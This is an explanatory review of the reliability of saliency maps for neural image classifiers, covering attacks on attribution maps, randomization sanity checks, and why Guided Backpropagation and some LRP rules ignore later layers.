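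At (0.5, 0.49) both neurons are active, the output is 0.99 + 0.01 = 1, and the gradient is (2, 0). At (0.49, 0.51) the second neuron is inactive. The output is still 1, but the gradient is (1, 1), so b goes from irrelevant to as important as a. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero also jump, from (1, 0) to (0.49, 0.51). Sarpong and Commey explain that, in general, a ReLU network's output is piecewise linear, so its gradient is constant within each piece and jumps between them.

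Dombrowski and colleagues explained this geometrically in their 2019 paper. All the images that give the same output form a surface, and the gradient at each image is perpendicular to it. Moving along the surface leaves the output unchanged, but the gradient changes direction quickly where the surface bends sharply. They proved that the change in the gradient's direction is at most the surface's sharpest curvature multiplied by the distance travelled along it. Two photographs that look alike may be much further apart along a winding surface than in a straight line, which raises this limit.

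At the kink of a ReLU the curvature is infinite, so the theorem applies to networks that use softplus instead:

softplus(x) = (1/β) log(1 + e^(βx))

This is a ReLU with its corner rounded off. A smaller β makes the corner rounder and lowers the limit on the curvature in proportion. In the toy network with β = 1, the same small step changes the gradient from (1.23, 0.23) to (1.23, 0.24).

Dombrowski and colleagues used softplus only to draw the maps and left the network unchanged. With β around 1, the maps for the manipulated photographs were again close to the original maps for all six methods. SmoothGrad had a similar effect but needed 10 to 50 passes through the network instead of one. Attackers who know about the smoothing can target the smoothed map directly, but they had much less success in the experiments.

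The number of pixels also affects how much an attacker can change the map. Ghorbani and colleagues show that in a one-neuron model, the relative change an attacker can cause in the gradient grows with the number of inputs, because many tiny changes add up. Their attacks were indeed weaker on CIFAR-10, whose images are much smaller than ImageNet's.

In their 2020 paper, Dombrowski and colleagues measured how much a smoother network helps keep maps stable under random noise. They trained one network in the ordinary way and another with weight decay (which keeps the weights small), softplus with β = 10, and a penalty on curvature. They then added noise with a standard deviation of 2.5% of the pixel range to the CIFAR-10 test images and computed the correlation between the maps before and after, where 1 means that the pattern did not change.

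| Method | Ordinary network | Smoother network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| Gradient × input | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| LRP | 0.91 | 0.98 |

Softplus accounts for only part of the gain. Weight decay alone raised the gradient's correlation from 0.32 to 0.45 and accuracy from 85.8% to 88.6%. Replacing the ReLUs with softplus at β = 10 then raised the correlation to 0.49. At β = 1 it reached 0.63, but accuracy dropped to 86.8%.

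### Is the map at fault, or the network?

Ghorbani and colleagues concede that the gradient correctly measures what it is supposed to measure, the network's sensitivity at one particular input, for both photographs. The sensitivity itself differs between the two, which limits what these attacks can prove. In the toy network, the maps (2, 0) and (1, 1) are both exactly right, and a map that stayed the same would be wrong at one of the two points.

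Robustness, meaning how little a map changes when the input changes slightly, is a different requirement from faithfulness. The constant shift is the cleaner test of a method because the two networks differ only in how their input is encoded, so they respond identically to the same change in an image and in its shifted copy. A network may respond quite differently to further changes in two photographs with the same label, and a faithful map should reflect that difference.

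A method can also easily be robust without being faithful. The outline-tracing program from the first section would score very well in the table above, so the table can't serve as a ranking of methods. LRP's 0.91 might mean that LRP captures something stable about the network, or that its maps depend rather little on the network.

The concession implies that the map reports the gradient accurately, but people rarely use a heatmap to learn the gradient at one exact arrangement of pixels. Ghorbani and colleagues describe a clinician who sees that one region of a pathology image mattered for a "malignant" prediction, and who then investigates that region or looks for similar features in other patients. If an invisible change to the image would have moved the highlight, the map is a poor basis for doing either.

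### Smoothing the map or smoothing the network

Smoothing the explanation can make maps steadier without changing the network. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) describes a drawback of techniques such as SmoothGrad, which explain a smoother surrogate that is less faithful to the original network. In the toy network, the gap is large at (0.5, 0.49), where the softplus version with β = 1 has a gradient of (1.23, 0.23) instead of (2, 0) and outputs about 2 instead of 1.

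*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) guarantees that no change to the image within a stated radius can alter the certified map. Within that radius, an attacker could not move the highlight from a truck to a cloud. The guarantee covers only stability, so it would also hold for a map that highlighted the cloud from the start.

Training a smoother network avoids the need for the surrogate, because the map then describes the network people use. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, compared several ways to do this. For each network, they searched for the small change to the image that most altered the gradient's direction while keeping the output close to the original. They scored the change in direction from 0, meaning no change, to a maximum of about 2. They used the gradient of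 the log-probability, which stays the same when g is added to every logit.

These are their results for ResNet50, a common image network, on a small set of photographs in ten categories:

| Change to the network | Map sensitivity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | 77% |
| Softplus swapped in after training | 0.00 | 10% |
| Softplus from the start of training | 0.10 | 75% |
| Curvature penalty in training | 0.11 | 84% |
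| Higher learning rate | 0.10 | 83% |

The steadiest maps came from a network that classified at chance. A similar problem can arise when only the explanation is smoothed. The real network keeps its accuracy, but the map may come from a surrogate that can no longer do the task.

The curvature penalty gave the best accuracy but made training about four times slower. Mehrpanah and colleagues favour the higher learning rate, which needs no extra computation. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights, and large steps tend to drive training away from solutions where the loss curves sharply as the weights change. The researchers prove, under idealised assumptions, that this also reduces curvature with respect to the input. A routine training setting can therefore make the maps of two similarly accurate networks differ greatly in stability, and Mehrpanah and colleagues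 complain that attribution papers seldom report the setting's effect.

They trained all these networks from scratch on small datasets. The benefit did not reliably extend to attention maps, which are based on the weights a transformer uses to combine information from different patches of the image. A softmax makes these weights sum to 1. A higher learning rate lets them concentrate on fewer patches, and that concentration made the maps easier to change.

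## Does the map depend on what the model has learned?

LRP produced the steadiest maps in the noise experiment, but a map can also be steady because it depends very little on the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this by replacing a network's learned weights with random ones, so that it classified at chance, and drawing the map again. If the new map looks like the trained network's map, then the map isn't showing anything the network learned.

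The model randomization test replaces the network's weights with random numbers. The label randomization test trains the network as usual, but on shuffled labels.

### Randomizing the weights

The main version of the first test, cascading randomization, works from the output back to the input:

1. Draw the map for an image using the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the last layer, which computes the logits, with random numbers. Draw the map for the same image and class again.
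3. Randomize the layer before it as well, draw another map, and continue until no trained weights are left.
4. Compare each new map with the original.

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) write the result as ρ(e, êₗ), where e is the original map, êₗ is the map after randomizing every layer from the last down to layer l, and ρ measures how similar the two maps are.

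A second version randomizes one layer at a time and leaves the others unchanged, so it can show which layers a map depends on. The cascade can't show this for the early layers, because it has already randomized all the later ones by the time it reaches them.

Adebayo and colleagues tested Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, and randomized its weights in 17 steps. They also used two small networks, a convolutional network with 99.2% accuracy on MNIST digits and a multilayer perceptron with 98.7%, and trained both designs on Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. They drew the random weights from a truncated normal distribution, and a uniform distribution gave the same results.

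### How similar are two maps?

People mostly use a saliency map to see which parts of the input matter more than others, so the researchers compared the order in which two maps rank the pixels. Spearman's rank correlation does this with the formula

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of pixels and dᵢ is the difference between pixel i's rank in one map and its rank in the other (the formula assumes no ties). The result is 1 if the order is the same, −1 if it is reversed, and around 0 if the two maps are unrelated.

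It matters a great deal whether the minus signs are dropped first. Take an image of four pixels with brightness 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1, and suppose the gradient is (1, −1, 1, −1) in the trained network and (−1, −1, 1, 1) in the random one. Gradient × input gives these maps:

- trained network: (0.1, −0.4, 0.7, −1)
- random network: (−0.1, −0.4, 0.7, 1)

Without their signs, both maps are the same as the image, so their rank correlation is 1. With the signs, the pixels' ranks, counting from the lowest value, are (3, 2, 4, 1) in the first map and (2, 1, 3, 4) in the second. The squared differences add up to 12, so the correlation is 1 − 72/60 = −0.2. A heatmap of absolute values would look the same for both maps, even though the brightest pixel has changed from the strongest evidence against the class to the strongest evidence for it.

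Rank correlation takes no account of where the pixels are. For the ImageNet photographs, the researchers therefore added the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images one small patch at a time:

SSIM(x, y) = (2μₓμᵧ + c₁)(2σₓᵧ + c₂) / ((μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂))

The μ terms are the average values in the two patches, σₓ² and σᵧ² are their variances, σₓᵧ is their covariance, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical patches score 1. Another measure compared the edge directions in the two maps.

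The researchers compared real maps of 50 photographs with random noise to see what counts as a low score. For the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients, the average score on every measure was within 0.005 of zero.

### Which maps changed?

The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed as the weights became random, and Adebayo and colleagues count both methods as passing. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map to add finer detail. In the conference version of the paper, Adebayo and colleagues report that neither method's maps changed, no matter how much of the network they randomized.

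Adebayo and colleagues later found that this claim was too strong. In an erratum on their code's web page, they explain that Guided Backpropagation is insensitive to the weights of the higher layers, but that randomizing the lower layers does distort its map. Even with every weight randomized, the map still looks very much like the input image, so they left their overall conclusion unchanged.

Another network, Inception v4, was trained to estimate children's ages from X-rays of their bones. Guided Backpropagation drew virtually indistinguishable maps for the trained network and for one with completely random weights. A doctor looking at the random network's map would see crisp, anatomically sensible outlines, even though that network had learned nothing about bones.

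Integrated gradients and gradient × input fell in between. For a photograph of a junco, a small bird, both maps still showed the bird's shape after several blocks of Inception v3 had been randomized. SSIM and the rank correlation of absolute values reflected this similarity, but the rank correlation of signed values dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

The four-pixel image above has the same problem, and the researchers confirmed the cause with real photographs. They multiplied each photograph separately by two random vectors, which stood in for noisy gradients, and compared the products. The products were similar even when the vectors were very different, because the photograph dominated both. Gradients often look noisy, so a method that multiplies them by the input could mostly return the input.

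For Inception v3, the curves for the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients coincide on the signed rank correlation. The gradient therefore did better than the other two only on the measures that reflect how the map looks. Integrated gradients are as sensitive to the weights as the gradient is when the signs are used, but people usually view maps of photographs as heatmaps of absolute values, where much of the visible structure may come from the photograph itself.

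The result for Grad-CAM also depends on the measure. Its SSIM scores for Inception v3 stayed high, close to those of Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM. One likely reason is that Grad-CAM maps are smooth and often blank over large areas. Two blank patches have the same mean and no variance, so their SSIM is 1 even if the highlighted regions elsewhere have moved.

The paper does not specify how much a map must change for its method to pass, which leaves room for judgement. In a short earlier paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), several of the same researchers had judged the gradient more harshly. They measured rank correlation over 200 images. For the gradient and integrated gradients, it fell at first, then held steady through the middle blocks of Inception v3. They concluded that maps from random networks were similar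 to maps from trained ones, with no exception for the gradient.

### Shuffling the labels

The label randomization test uses a network that has learned something. This avoids a possible objection to testing networks with random weights, which is that nobody would want to explain a network that can't do anything. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 0 might have the label 7, and trained the network until it got more than 95% of these labels right. It had to memorize the images, because their content was no longer related to their labels, and it did no better than guessing on new images. The researchers then drew maps of the same test images for this network and for one trained on the true labels.

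They give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If a scan's map is the same whether the network learned real diagnoses or random ones, the map can't explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

On MNIST and Fashion MNIST, the gradient maps and their SmoothGrad versions changed substantially, and the Grad-CAM maps broke up into more disconnected patches. Guided Backpropagation maps also changed visibly but still gave positive scores to most of the digit. For gradient × input and integrated gradients, many signs flipped while the shape of the digit remained. This effect was strongest on MNIST, where both methods always give the black background a score of 0. The researchers warn that an analyst could easily mistake these maps for legitimate explanations.

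This test takes more work because it requires training a second network until it has memorized its data. The researchers ran it only on the two sets of small images.

### Why edges appear without learning

The outline-tracing program from the first section is an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network or training data. Adebayo and colleagues placed its output beside saliency maps of three photographs and found a striking resemblance. The closest maps by SSIM came from Guided Backpropagation and its variants, which were also the methods least sensitive to randomization.

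An edge detector can seem to explain a prediction. Given a photo of a bird, it traces the bird's outline, and a viewer who knows that the network said "bird" will probably find this convincing. The researchers call this a risk of confirmation bias.

To see where the edges might come from, they analysed a network with a single convolutional layer. It slides one 3 × 3 filter over the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results:

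l(x) = Σᵢⱼ ReLU((w ∗ x)ᵢⱼ)

Let aᵢⱼ be 1 where the ReLU is active and 0 where it is not. Away from the borders, the gradient at a pixel is then

∂l/∂xᵢⱼ = Σₖ Σₘ aᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₘ wₖₘ

with k and m running from −1 to 1. The brightness of the pixel doesn't appear in this formula. Only the filter does, together with the pattern of active and inactive ReLUs around the pixel. In a region of uniform brightness, every ReLU gets the same sum, so the pattern is the same everywhere and so is the gradient. At an edge the pattern can change, and the gradient changes with it.

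A single row of pixels is enough to see this. Suppose a filter computes −2 times the pixel on the left, plus the pixel itself, plus 2 times the pixel on the right. These weights are arbitrary, and nobody has trained them. Apply the filter to a row that drops from bright to dark:

| Pixel | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Filter output | 1 | 1 | −0.6 | −1.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
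| ReLU active? | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Gradient | 1 | 3 | 2 | −2 | −1 | 1 |

Pixels 1 and 8 continue the bright and dark regions. The gradient is 1 in both flat regions, although one is five times as bright as the other, and it differs from 1 only near the drop. If the row went from dark to bright instead, this filter would keep every ReLU active and the map would show no edge. But a real first layer has many filters, and some would respond to that edge.

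The analysis proves that a saliency map can show edges without any learning. For deep networks, the researchers say only that a similar principle may apply when layers are stacked. In the one-layer network, the plain gradient also acts like an edge detector, even though it passed the randomization test on deep networks. The analysis also doesn't explain why Guided Backpropagation in particular is insensitive to the later layers. That insensitivity comes from the way the method alters the backward pass.

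They also analysed a linear model, f(x) = w·x, where no edges appear. The gradient is w itself, so random weights turn the map into white noise. Integrated gradients give a noisy copy of the input. The paper gives these scores as (x − x̄) ⊙ w/2, where x̄ is the baseline and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel, but the standard definition doesn't give the factor of 1/2. The gradient is w at every point on the path, so its average is w and the scores are (x − x̄) ⊙ w. For the earlier example f = 2a − b at (1, 0.5), the printed formula would give (1, −0.25), which violates completeness because the scores add up to 0.75 instead of the full change of 1.5. The error doesn't affect the argument, because halving every score leaves the ranking and the appearance of the map unchanged.

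### What a pass or a fail means

Adebayo and colleagues observe that every explanation method has invariances, which are changes to the model or the data that don't alter its maps. A method is unsuitable for a task if one of its invariances conflicts with what the task needs. Someone debugging a network wants to know what went wrong in its weights, so a map that stays the same when the weights are randomized is no use to them. It is also no use to someone who wants to know what relationship between images and labels the network has learned.

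A saliency method that depends only on the architecture may still be useful for tasks other than explaining what a model has learned. A convolutional network with random weights already extracts structure from an image. Adebayo and colleagues cite an MNIST experiment in which features from an untrained convolutional network gave an error rate of only 2%. We could therefore use such a method to learn something about what an architecture picks up before training. But people rarely want a saliency map for that purpose, and the researchers would accept the method only where knowing the architecture is enough.

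Sarpong and Commey call the checks necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass both and still be uninformative. The random-static program from the first section would be an example if it computed its static from the network's weights. It would then produce the same map every time for a given network, and an unrelated map if any weight changed. After randomization, its rank correlation would be close to zero, as low as in the researchers' comparisons with pure noise, yet the map would contain no information about the image.

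Studies of trained networks give similar evidence. In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, Cedro and Chlebus (2026) trained or fine-tuned 11 image classifiers and drew maps with five methods, including the gradient, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM. When they started from a network already trained on a large image collection, the maps usually depended more on the learned weights but were not consistently better at matching the regions that people had marked as relevant. A mismatch doesn't prove that a map is wrong, but these results show that a map can be more sensitive to the weights without looking more sensible.

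Researchers have since used the test to rank methods, treating a faster fall in similarity as a sign of a more faithful method. Ranking methods requires more from the test than ruling them out, and the random-static program would rank first. Hedström and colleagues also list objections to the order in which the test randomizes the layers, how the maps are processed and the similarity measures.

### Object detectors

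An object detector draws a box around each object in a picture and names what is inside, so a map can explain either the name or one side of the box. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, ran cascading randomization on three detectors, using Guided Backpropagation and integrated gradients, each with and without SmoothGrad. They inspected the maps for 15 images and scored them on six criteria. A combination gained a point if, for example, the texture of the map changed, and lost one if the random network's map still traced edges or showed artefacts. The highest possible score was 7:

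| Detector | Guided Backpropagation | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD512 | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

SmoothGrad made no difference to any score. Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends more on the detector than on the saliency method. They explain that Guided Backpropagation got a perfect score on EfficientDet-D0 because the method differs from the plain gradient only at ReLUs, and this detector has none, so the two methods produce identical maps. On Faster R-CNN, the random network produced a checkerboard pattern that moved as the weights changed, but SSIM stayed high because the pattern was still a checkerboard.

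For the label test, they trained an SSD detector on sonar images of marine debris with random class labels and noisy box positions. Every method's maps differed from those of a properly trained detector, though for some objects only in intensity and texture. Their conclusions go further than this evidence. They write that only EfficientDet-D0 passes both tests, but they describe the label test only for SSD, where no method failed. They also write that all the methods pass the model randomization test, which seems to contradict their remark that Faster R-CNN fails it. Their evidence supports the narrower conclusion that a saliency method's test result on one network may not hold for another.

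### Newer methods and transformers

Papers that introduce a saliency method now commonly include the test. *Visual Explanations via Iterated Integrated Attributions* (2023) reports that its method passes both the cascading and the one-layer-at-a-time versions on VGG-19, a convolutional network. Other papers apply the test to vision transformers, which process an image as patches. In *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025), randomizing a transformer's attention layers from the top down destroyed the maps. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) tests a transformer designed to produce its own maps and reports low similarity between the maps from before and after randomization. The similarity was higher by Pearson correlation, which compares the scores themselves, than by rank correlation.

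The choice of measure mattered much more in *qZACH-ViT* (2026), which tests another transformer that produces its own maps. After full randomization, the cosine similarity between the old and new maps was 0.963, where 1 means that they are proportional. Yet the rank correlation between their patches was negative, and the top tenth of the patches overlapped by 0.109, when chance would give 0.10. Cosine similarity stayed high even though the maps had lost almost all their information about which patches mattered most.

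This happens because the maps are smooth and have no negative scores. The maps (0.9, 1, 1.1) and (1.1, 1, 0.9) rank three patches in opposite orders, but their cosine similarity is 0.99 because all the scores are close to 1. Integrated gradients had a cosine similarity of 0.628 in the same experiment. A reader who saw only these two figures would conclude that the transformer's own maps hardly depended on its weights.

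Two maps can look alike even when the calculations that produced them differ. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes the gradient and LRP as sending scores along many paths from the output to the input, and measures the distance between two networks' distributions of paths. Under cascading randomization, this distance separated trained from random networks even where their maps stayed alike. In these cases the attribution method does use the learned weights, but the map doesn't show the difference because it adds up all the paths that end at each pixel. The paper points out that reliability matters more now that researchers use attributions to correct faults in vision models and to locate the parts of a language model that perform a task. If the scores don't depend on the weights, those procedures can go wrong even if no one looks at a heatmap.

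## Why do some methods ignore the later layers of a network?

The last layers of an image classifier turn the patterns found by earlier layers into a score for each class. A map that ignores these layers can't explain why the network chose "cat" over "dog". We can test for this without randomizing any weights by comparing a method's maps for two different classes on the same photograph. If the maps match, the method is class-insensitive. Guided Backpropagation and many forms of LRP have this problem because of how they alter the backward pass.

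### How Guided Backpropagation redraws the photograph

*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) compared Guided Backpropagation with the gradient and with DeconvNet, an older method. Like Guided Backpropagation, DeconvNet discards negative signals at each ReLU in the backward pass, but it ignores whether the ReLU was active in the forward pass.

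One proof starts with a small network that has a convolutional layer, a ReLU and a layer of class weights, with all weights random. It shows that with enough filters, Guided Backpropagation approximately returns the input photograph, whichever class is being explained.

To see why, suppose a two-pixel patch has values (2, 1) and the network has eight filters pointing in evenly spaced directions. A ReLU is active only if the angle between its filter and the patch is less than 90 degrees, so the active filters are (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7), (0, 1) and (0.7, −0.7). They add up to (2.4, 1), which is close to the patch even though the filters are untrained.

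In the backward pass, each active filter is multiplied by a signal from the layer above, and in a random network about half of these signals are negative. If the four signals are 1, −1, 1 and −1, the gradient is (−0.4, 1), which looks nothing like the patch. Guided Backpropagation discards the two negative signals and gets (1, 1). With hundreds of filters instead of eight, the sum settles on the direction of the patch. For Gaussian filters with standard deviation c and a patch y, the average, counting inactive filters as zero, is

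(c / √(2π)) × y / ‖y‖

Dividing by the patch's length ‖y‖ removes its overall brightness, so the proof assumes that every patch has the same length. The lengths differ in a real photograph, so the result would be a copy with the brightness evened out.

DeconvNet adds up the inactive filters as well as the active ones. Together they point in every direction and cancel, so its map for the small network is noise. If the network has a max-pooling layer, which keeps only the largest value in each small window, the backward signal returns only to the neuron that had that value. That neuron was probably active, so DeconvNet's map starts to reproduce the photograph too.

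The redrawing also depends on each filter covering only a small patch of the image. A 3 × 3 colour filter has 27 weights, and Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand such filters would bring the error below 0.1. A neuron connected to a whole photograph has about 150,000 weights, so a network of such neurons would need far more than a thousand. In their experiments, a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden neurons redrew a shrunken photograph less well than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

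### What training changes

The proof assumes random weights, so it doesn't cover trained networks. Nie and colleagues argue that after training, the map copies only part of the image. Filters in the first layer mostly respond to edges, so flat patches disappear from the map, and later convolutional layers remove more of the background. A Guided Backpropagation map therefore reflects some of what the convolutional layers have learned, unlike the output of an edge detector.

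Their explanation for why the class makes no difference is less secure. They found that two neurons in VGG16's first dense layer had nearly the same distribution of weights, and they infer that all neurons in this layer send back nearly the same picture. But neurons with identical distributions can have the weights attached to different inputs, so they could send back different pictures.

The direct tests are more convincing. Nie and colleagues kept VGG16's trained convolutional layers, randomized its dense layers, and got almost the same Guided Backpropagation map. They also drew maps for two randomly chosen classes on each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs. The two maps were much more alike for Guided Backpropagation and DeconvNet than for the gradient. In another test, they altered a photograph of a panda slightly so that VGG16 labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed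 greatly, but the Guided Backpropagation and DeconvNet maps barely changed.

The panda test is better evidence against the two methods whose maps stayed the same than for the gradient. Nie and colleagues take the result as evidence that the gradient highlights the pixels that matter to the class. This goes too far, because Ghorbani and colleagues showed that the gradient can also change greatly when the label stays the same.

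### Why a chain of positive shares forgets the class

The z⁺ rule is a form of LRP that passes back only positive contributions. If neuron j receives wᵢⱼhᵢ from each neuron i below it, the share of its relevance that goes to neuron i is

[wᵢⱼhᵢ]⁺ / Σₖ [wₖⱼhₖ]⁺

where [ ]⁺ turns negative numbers into zero. For the earlier example f = 2a − b at (1, 0.5), all of the output of 1.5 goes to a, and b gets nothing. Deep Taylor decomposition uses this rule, as does a method called Excitation Backpropagation. In the LRP literature it is LRP-α1β0, where α is the weight on positive contributions and β the weight on negative ones.

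*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) explains why the rule's map hardly depends on the chosen class. The shares for each layer form a matrix with no negative entries, and the map is the product of these matrices applied to the score of the chosen class. This product tends towards a rank-one matrix, whose columns all point in the same direction. The map at the input is then the same whatever relevance we start with at the output, apart from its overall scale and sign.

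Take a network with two classes, two pixels and the same matrix at every layer, with rows (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6). Starting with a relevance of 1 on one class gives these maps:

| Layers | Map for class 1 | Map for class 2 | Angle between the maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) | 22.6° |
| 2 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) | 4.6° |
| 3 | (0.504, 0.496) | (0.496, 0.504) | 0.9° |
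| 5 | (0.50016, 0.49984) | (0.49984, 0.50016) | 0.04° |

Each layer divides the difference by five. After five layers, the two maps differ by 0.00032 at each pixel, too little to see in a heatmap.

Sixt and colleagues picture this as a shrinking cone. The columns of the first layer's matrix are vectors with no negative coordinates, and they mark the edges of a cone. Multiplying by the next matrix mixes these vectors in positive amounts, so the new vectors must lie inside the old cone. Each further layer narrows it. The first layer sets the range of possible maps, and the last layer, which distinguishes between the classes, can hardly change the map.

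Their theorem applies to an infinite sequence of non-negative matrices whose sizes stay bounded and whose entries approach a limit. In that limit, no column may be zero and no two columns may be orthogonal. Because the entries are non-negative, two columns are orthogonal only when their neurons share no inputs from the layer below. The identity matrix has orthogonal columns and passes each neuron's relevance down without mixing, so the cone never shrinks.

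Dense layers meet these conditions, according to Sixt and colleagues. Convolutions with 1 × 1 filters never mix positions in the image, so the relevance converges only within each position. Larger filters overlap, so they mix neighbouring positions, but more slowly than dense layers do.

The theorem is about infinitely many layers, but VGG16 has only 16, so Sixt and colleagues multiplied random matrices shaped like VGG16's layers, treating each convolution as 1 × 1. When the matrices had no negative entries, the columns of the product converged exponentially fast. After seven multiplications, they were identical up to the computer's rounding error, even though half the entries in the matrices were zero.

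### Which methods converge in real networks?

Sixt and colleagues used 200 images to test VGG16, ResNet50 and a six-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. They replaced the relevance at a late layer with random numbers and sent it back towards the input using the method's own rules. They did this with five different sets of random numbers per image, which gave them 1,000 paths. They then computed the cosine similarity between the results at each layer, a measure they call cosine similarity convergence. If the similarity reaches 1, the method has lost whatever distinguished the two starting points.

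Only DeepLIFT and the basic form of LRP, which in these networks is equivalent to gradient × input, clearly avoided convergence. Almost all the other modified backpropagation methods reached a similarity of at least 0.99. The z⁺ rule and PatternNet were among the fastest to converge, and the z⁺ rule's median similarity was within a millionth of 1 even in the six-layer network. PatternAttribution converged more slowly but still exponentially. Sixt and colleagues could not prove that it must converge, and their explanation rests on measurements from a single set of patterns.

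They also compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class. The SSIM between the two maps was very close to 1 for the converging methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. In one example, they used the z⁺ rule to explain "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" for the same photograph on VGG16. After scaling both maps from 0 to 1, they report a total absolute difference of 0.000371.

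*Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) had already reported that LRP maps on three standard networks highlighted the same foreground objects whatever the class. Others had noticed the problem too, and Sixt and colleagues offer reasons it didn't attract more attention. An ImageNet photograph usually contains objects of only one class, so a map that always highlights the main object looks right. If a map looks wrong, it is easy to blame the network. They add that the problem may not matter much for some uses. In brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease, for instance, local low-level features may be enough to predict the disease, and the scan would contain little evidence for a competing class.

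### How negative relevance keeps the classes apart

DeepLIFT tracks positive and negative relevance separately, but the two can turn into each other, because negative relevance becomes positive when it passes back through a negative weight. To test whether this exchange was what mattered, Sixt and colleagues removed it by passing positive relevance only through positive weights and negative relevance only through negative ones, and this version of DeepLIFT converged.

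In the two-pixel example, we can replace the matrix with one whose rows are (1.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1.5). The columns still sum to 1, but each layer doubles the difference between the classes. After five layers, the maps are (16.5, −15.5) and (−15.5, 16.5). They are easy to tell apart, but the large positive and negative scores nearly cancel, and the same doubling would magnify any small irrelevant difference in the relevance.

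Reducing convergence can similarly make real saliency maps noisier. LRP-α2β1 gives negative contributions some weight but still converges. LRP-α5β4 gives them more weight and converges less on VGG16, but its maps are noisier. On ResNet50, it still converges considerably.

### Which versions of LRP are affected?

LRP's developers had already begun to combine rules. A common composite uses the basic rule in the dense layers, where negative relevance can keep the classes distinct, and in the convolutional layers it uses a rule that favours positive contributions. Sixt and colleagues tested such composites and found that VGG16's maps now changed when they randomized its weights. But mostly, whole regions became brighter or dimmer while the details within them stayed the same. On ResNet50, which has only one dense layer, the composites still converged across the whole image.

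*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) reports a better result for a composite of rules, which did well on a test that places photographs of different classes in a grid and checks whether the map for a class highlights the right one. The paper explains that the basic rule gets the signs right in the final layer and the rule applied after it preserves them. This is compatible with what Sixt and colleagues saw on VGG16, because a map can pass the grid test by highlighting the right region even if the details inside that region don't depend on the class.

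The composite in the grid test uses a newer rule, LRP-γ, in most of its convolutional layers. It multiplies positive weights by 1 + γ before dividing up the relevance. On f = 2a − b at (1, 0.5), the scores change with γ as follows:

| γ | Score of a | Score of b |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (basic LRP) | 2 | −0.5 |
| 0.25 | 1.88 | −0.38 |
| 1 | 1.71 | −0.21 |
| Infinite (z⁺ rule) | 1.5 | 0 |

So LRP-γ ranges from a rule that doesn't converge to one that does. Maeß, Montavon and colleagues (2025), who include developers of LRP, use LRP-γ to study the problem in *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis*. They acknowledge Sixt and colleagues' finding that the maps collapse "under certain conditions", and treat the collapse as the extreme case of a trade-off between stability and sensitivity to the class.

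One way to compare the maps for different classes is to scale each map to sum to 1, put them side by side in a matrix, and compute its singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix transmits each of its independent patterns. If only the first singular value is above zero, every class gets the same map. If the first is very large, the method can amplify noise. There is a proven limit on how much LRP-γ can amplify the relevance, and this limit falls as γ rises, quickly at first and then more slowly. This suggests a "sweet spot" for γ where the maps are steady but still differ between classes.

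The combined score for a method is the overall size of all the singular values divided by the first. It can be used to detect a collapse, but a high score isn't evidence that the method is faithful to the network. A program could get the highest possible score without looking at the network by assigning each class its own equal-sized block of pixels.

This answers the criticism for some versions of LRP but not for the z⁺ rule. The label "LRP" on a heatmap is therefore of little use unless the caption also gives the rule applied at each layer. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), Binder, Weber and colleagues, another group that includes LRP's developers, used the basic rule in VGG16's dense layers and lowered γ from 1 to 0.01 across the convolutional layers. Much of the map still persisted when they randomized the later layers, and they argue that an accurate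 map should partly persist.

### One explanation for both families

The matrix argument doesn't apply directly to Guided Backpropagation, because the method's weights can be negative and its extra ReLU makes the backward pass nonlinear. Nie and colleagues' proof doesn't cover LRP. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) proposes an account that covers Guided Backpropagation, the z⁺ rule, deep Taylor decomposition and RectGrad, which drops weak backward signals as well as negative ones.

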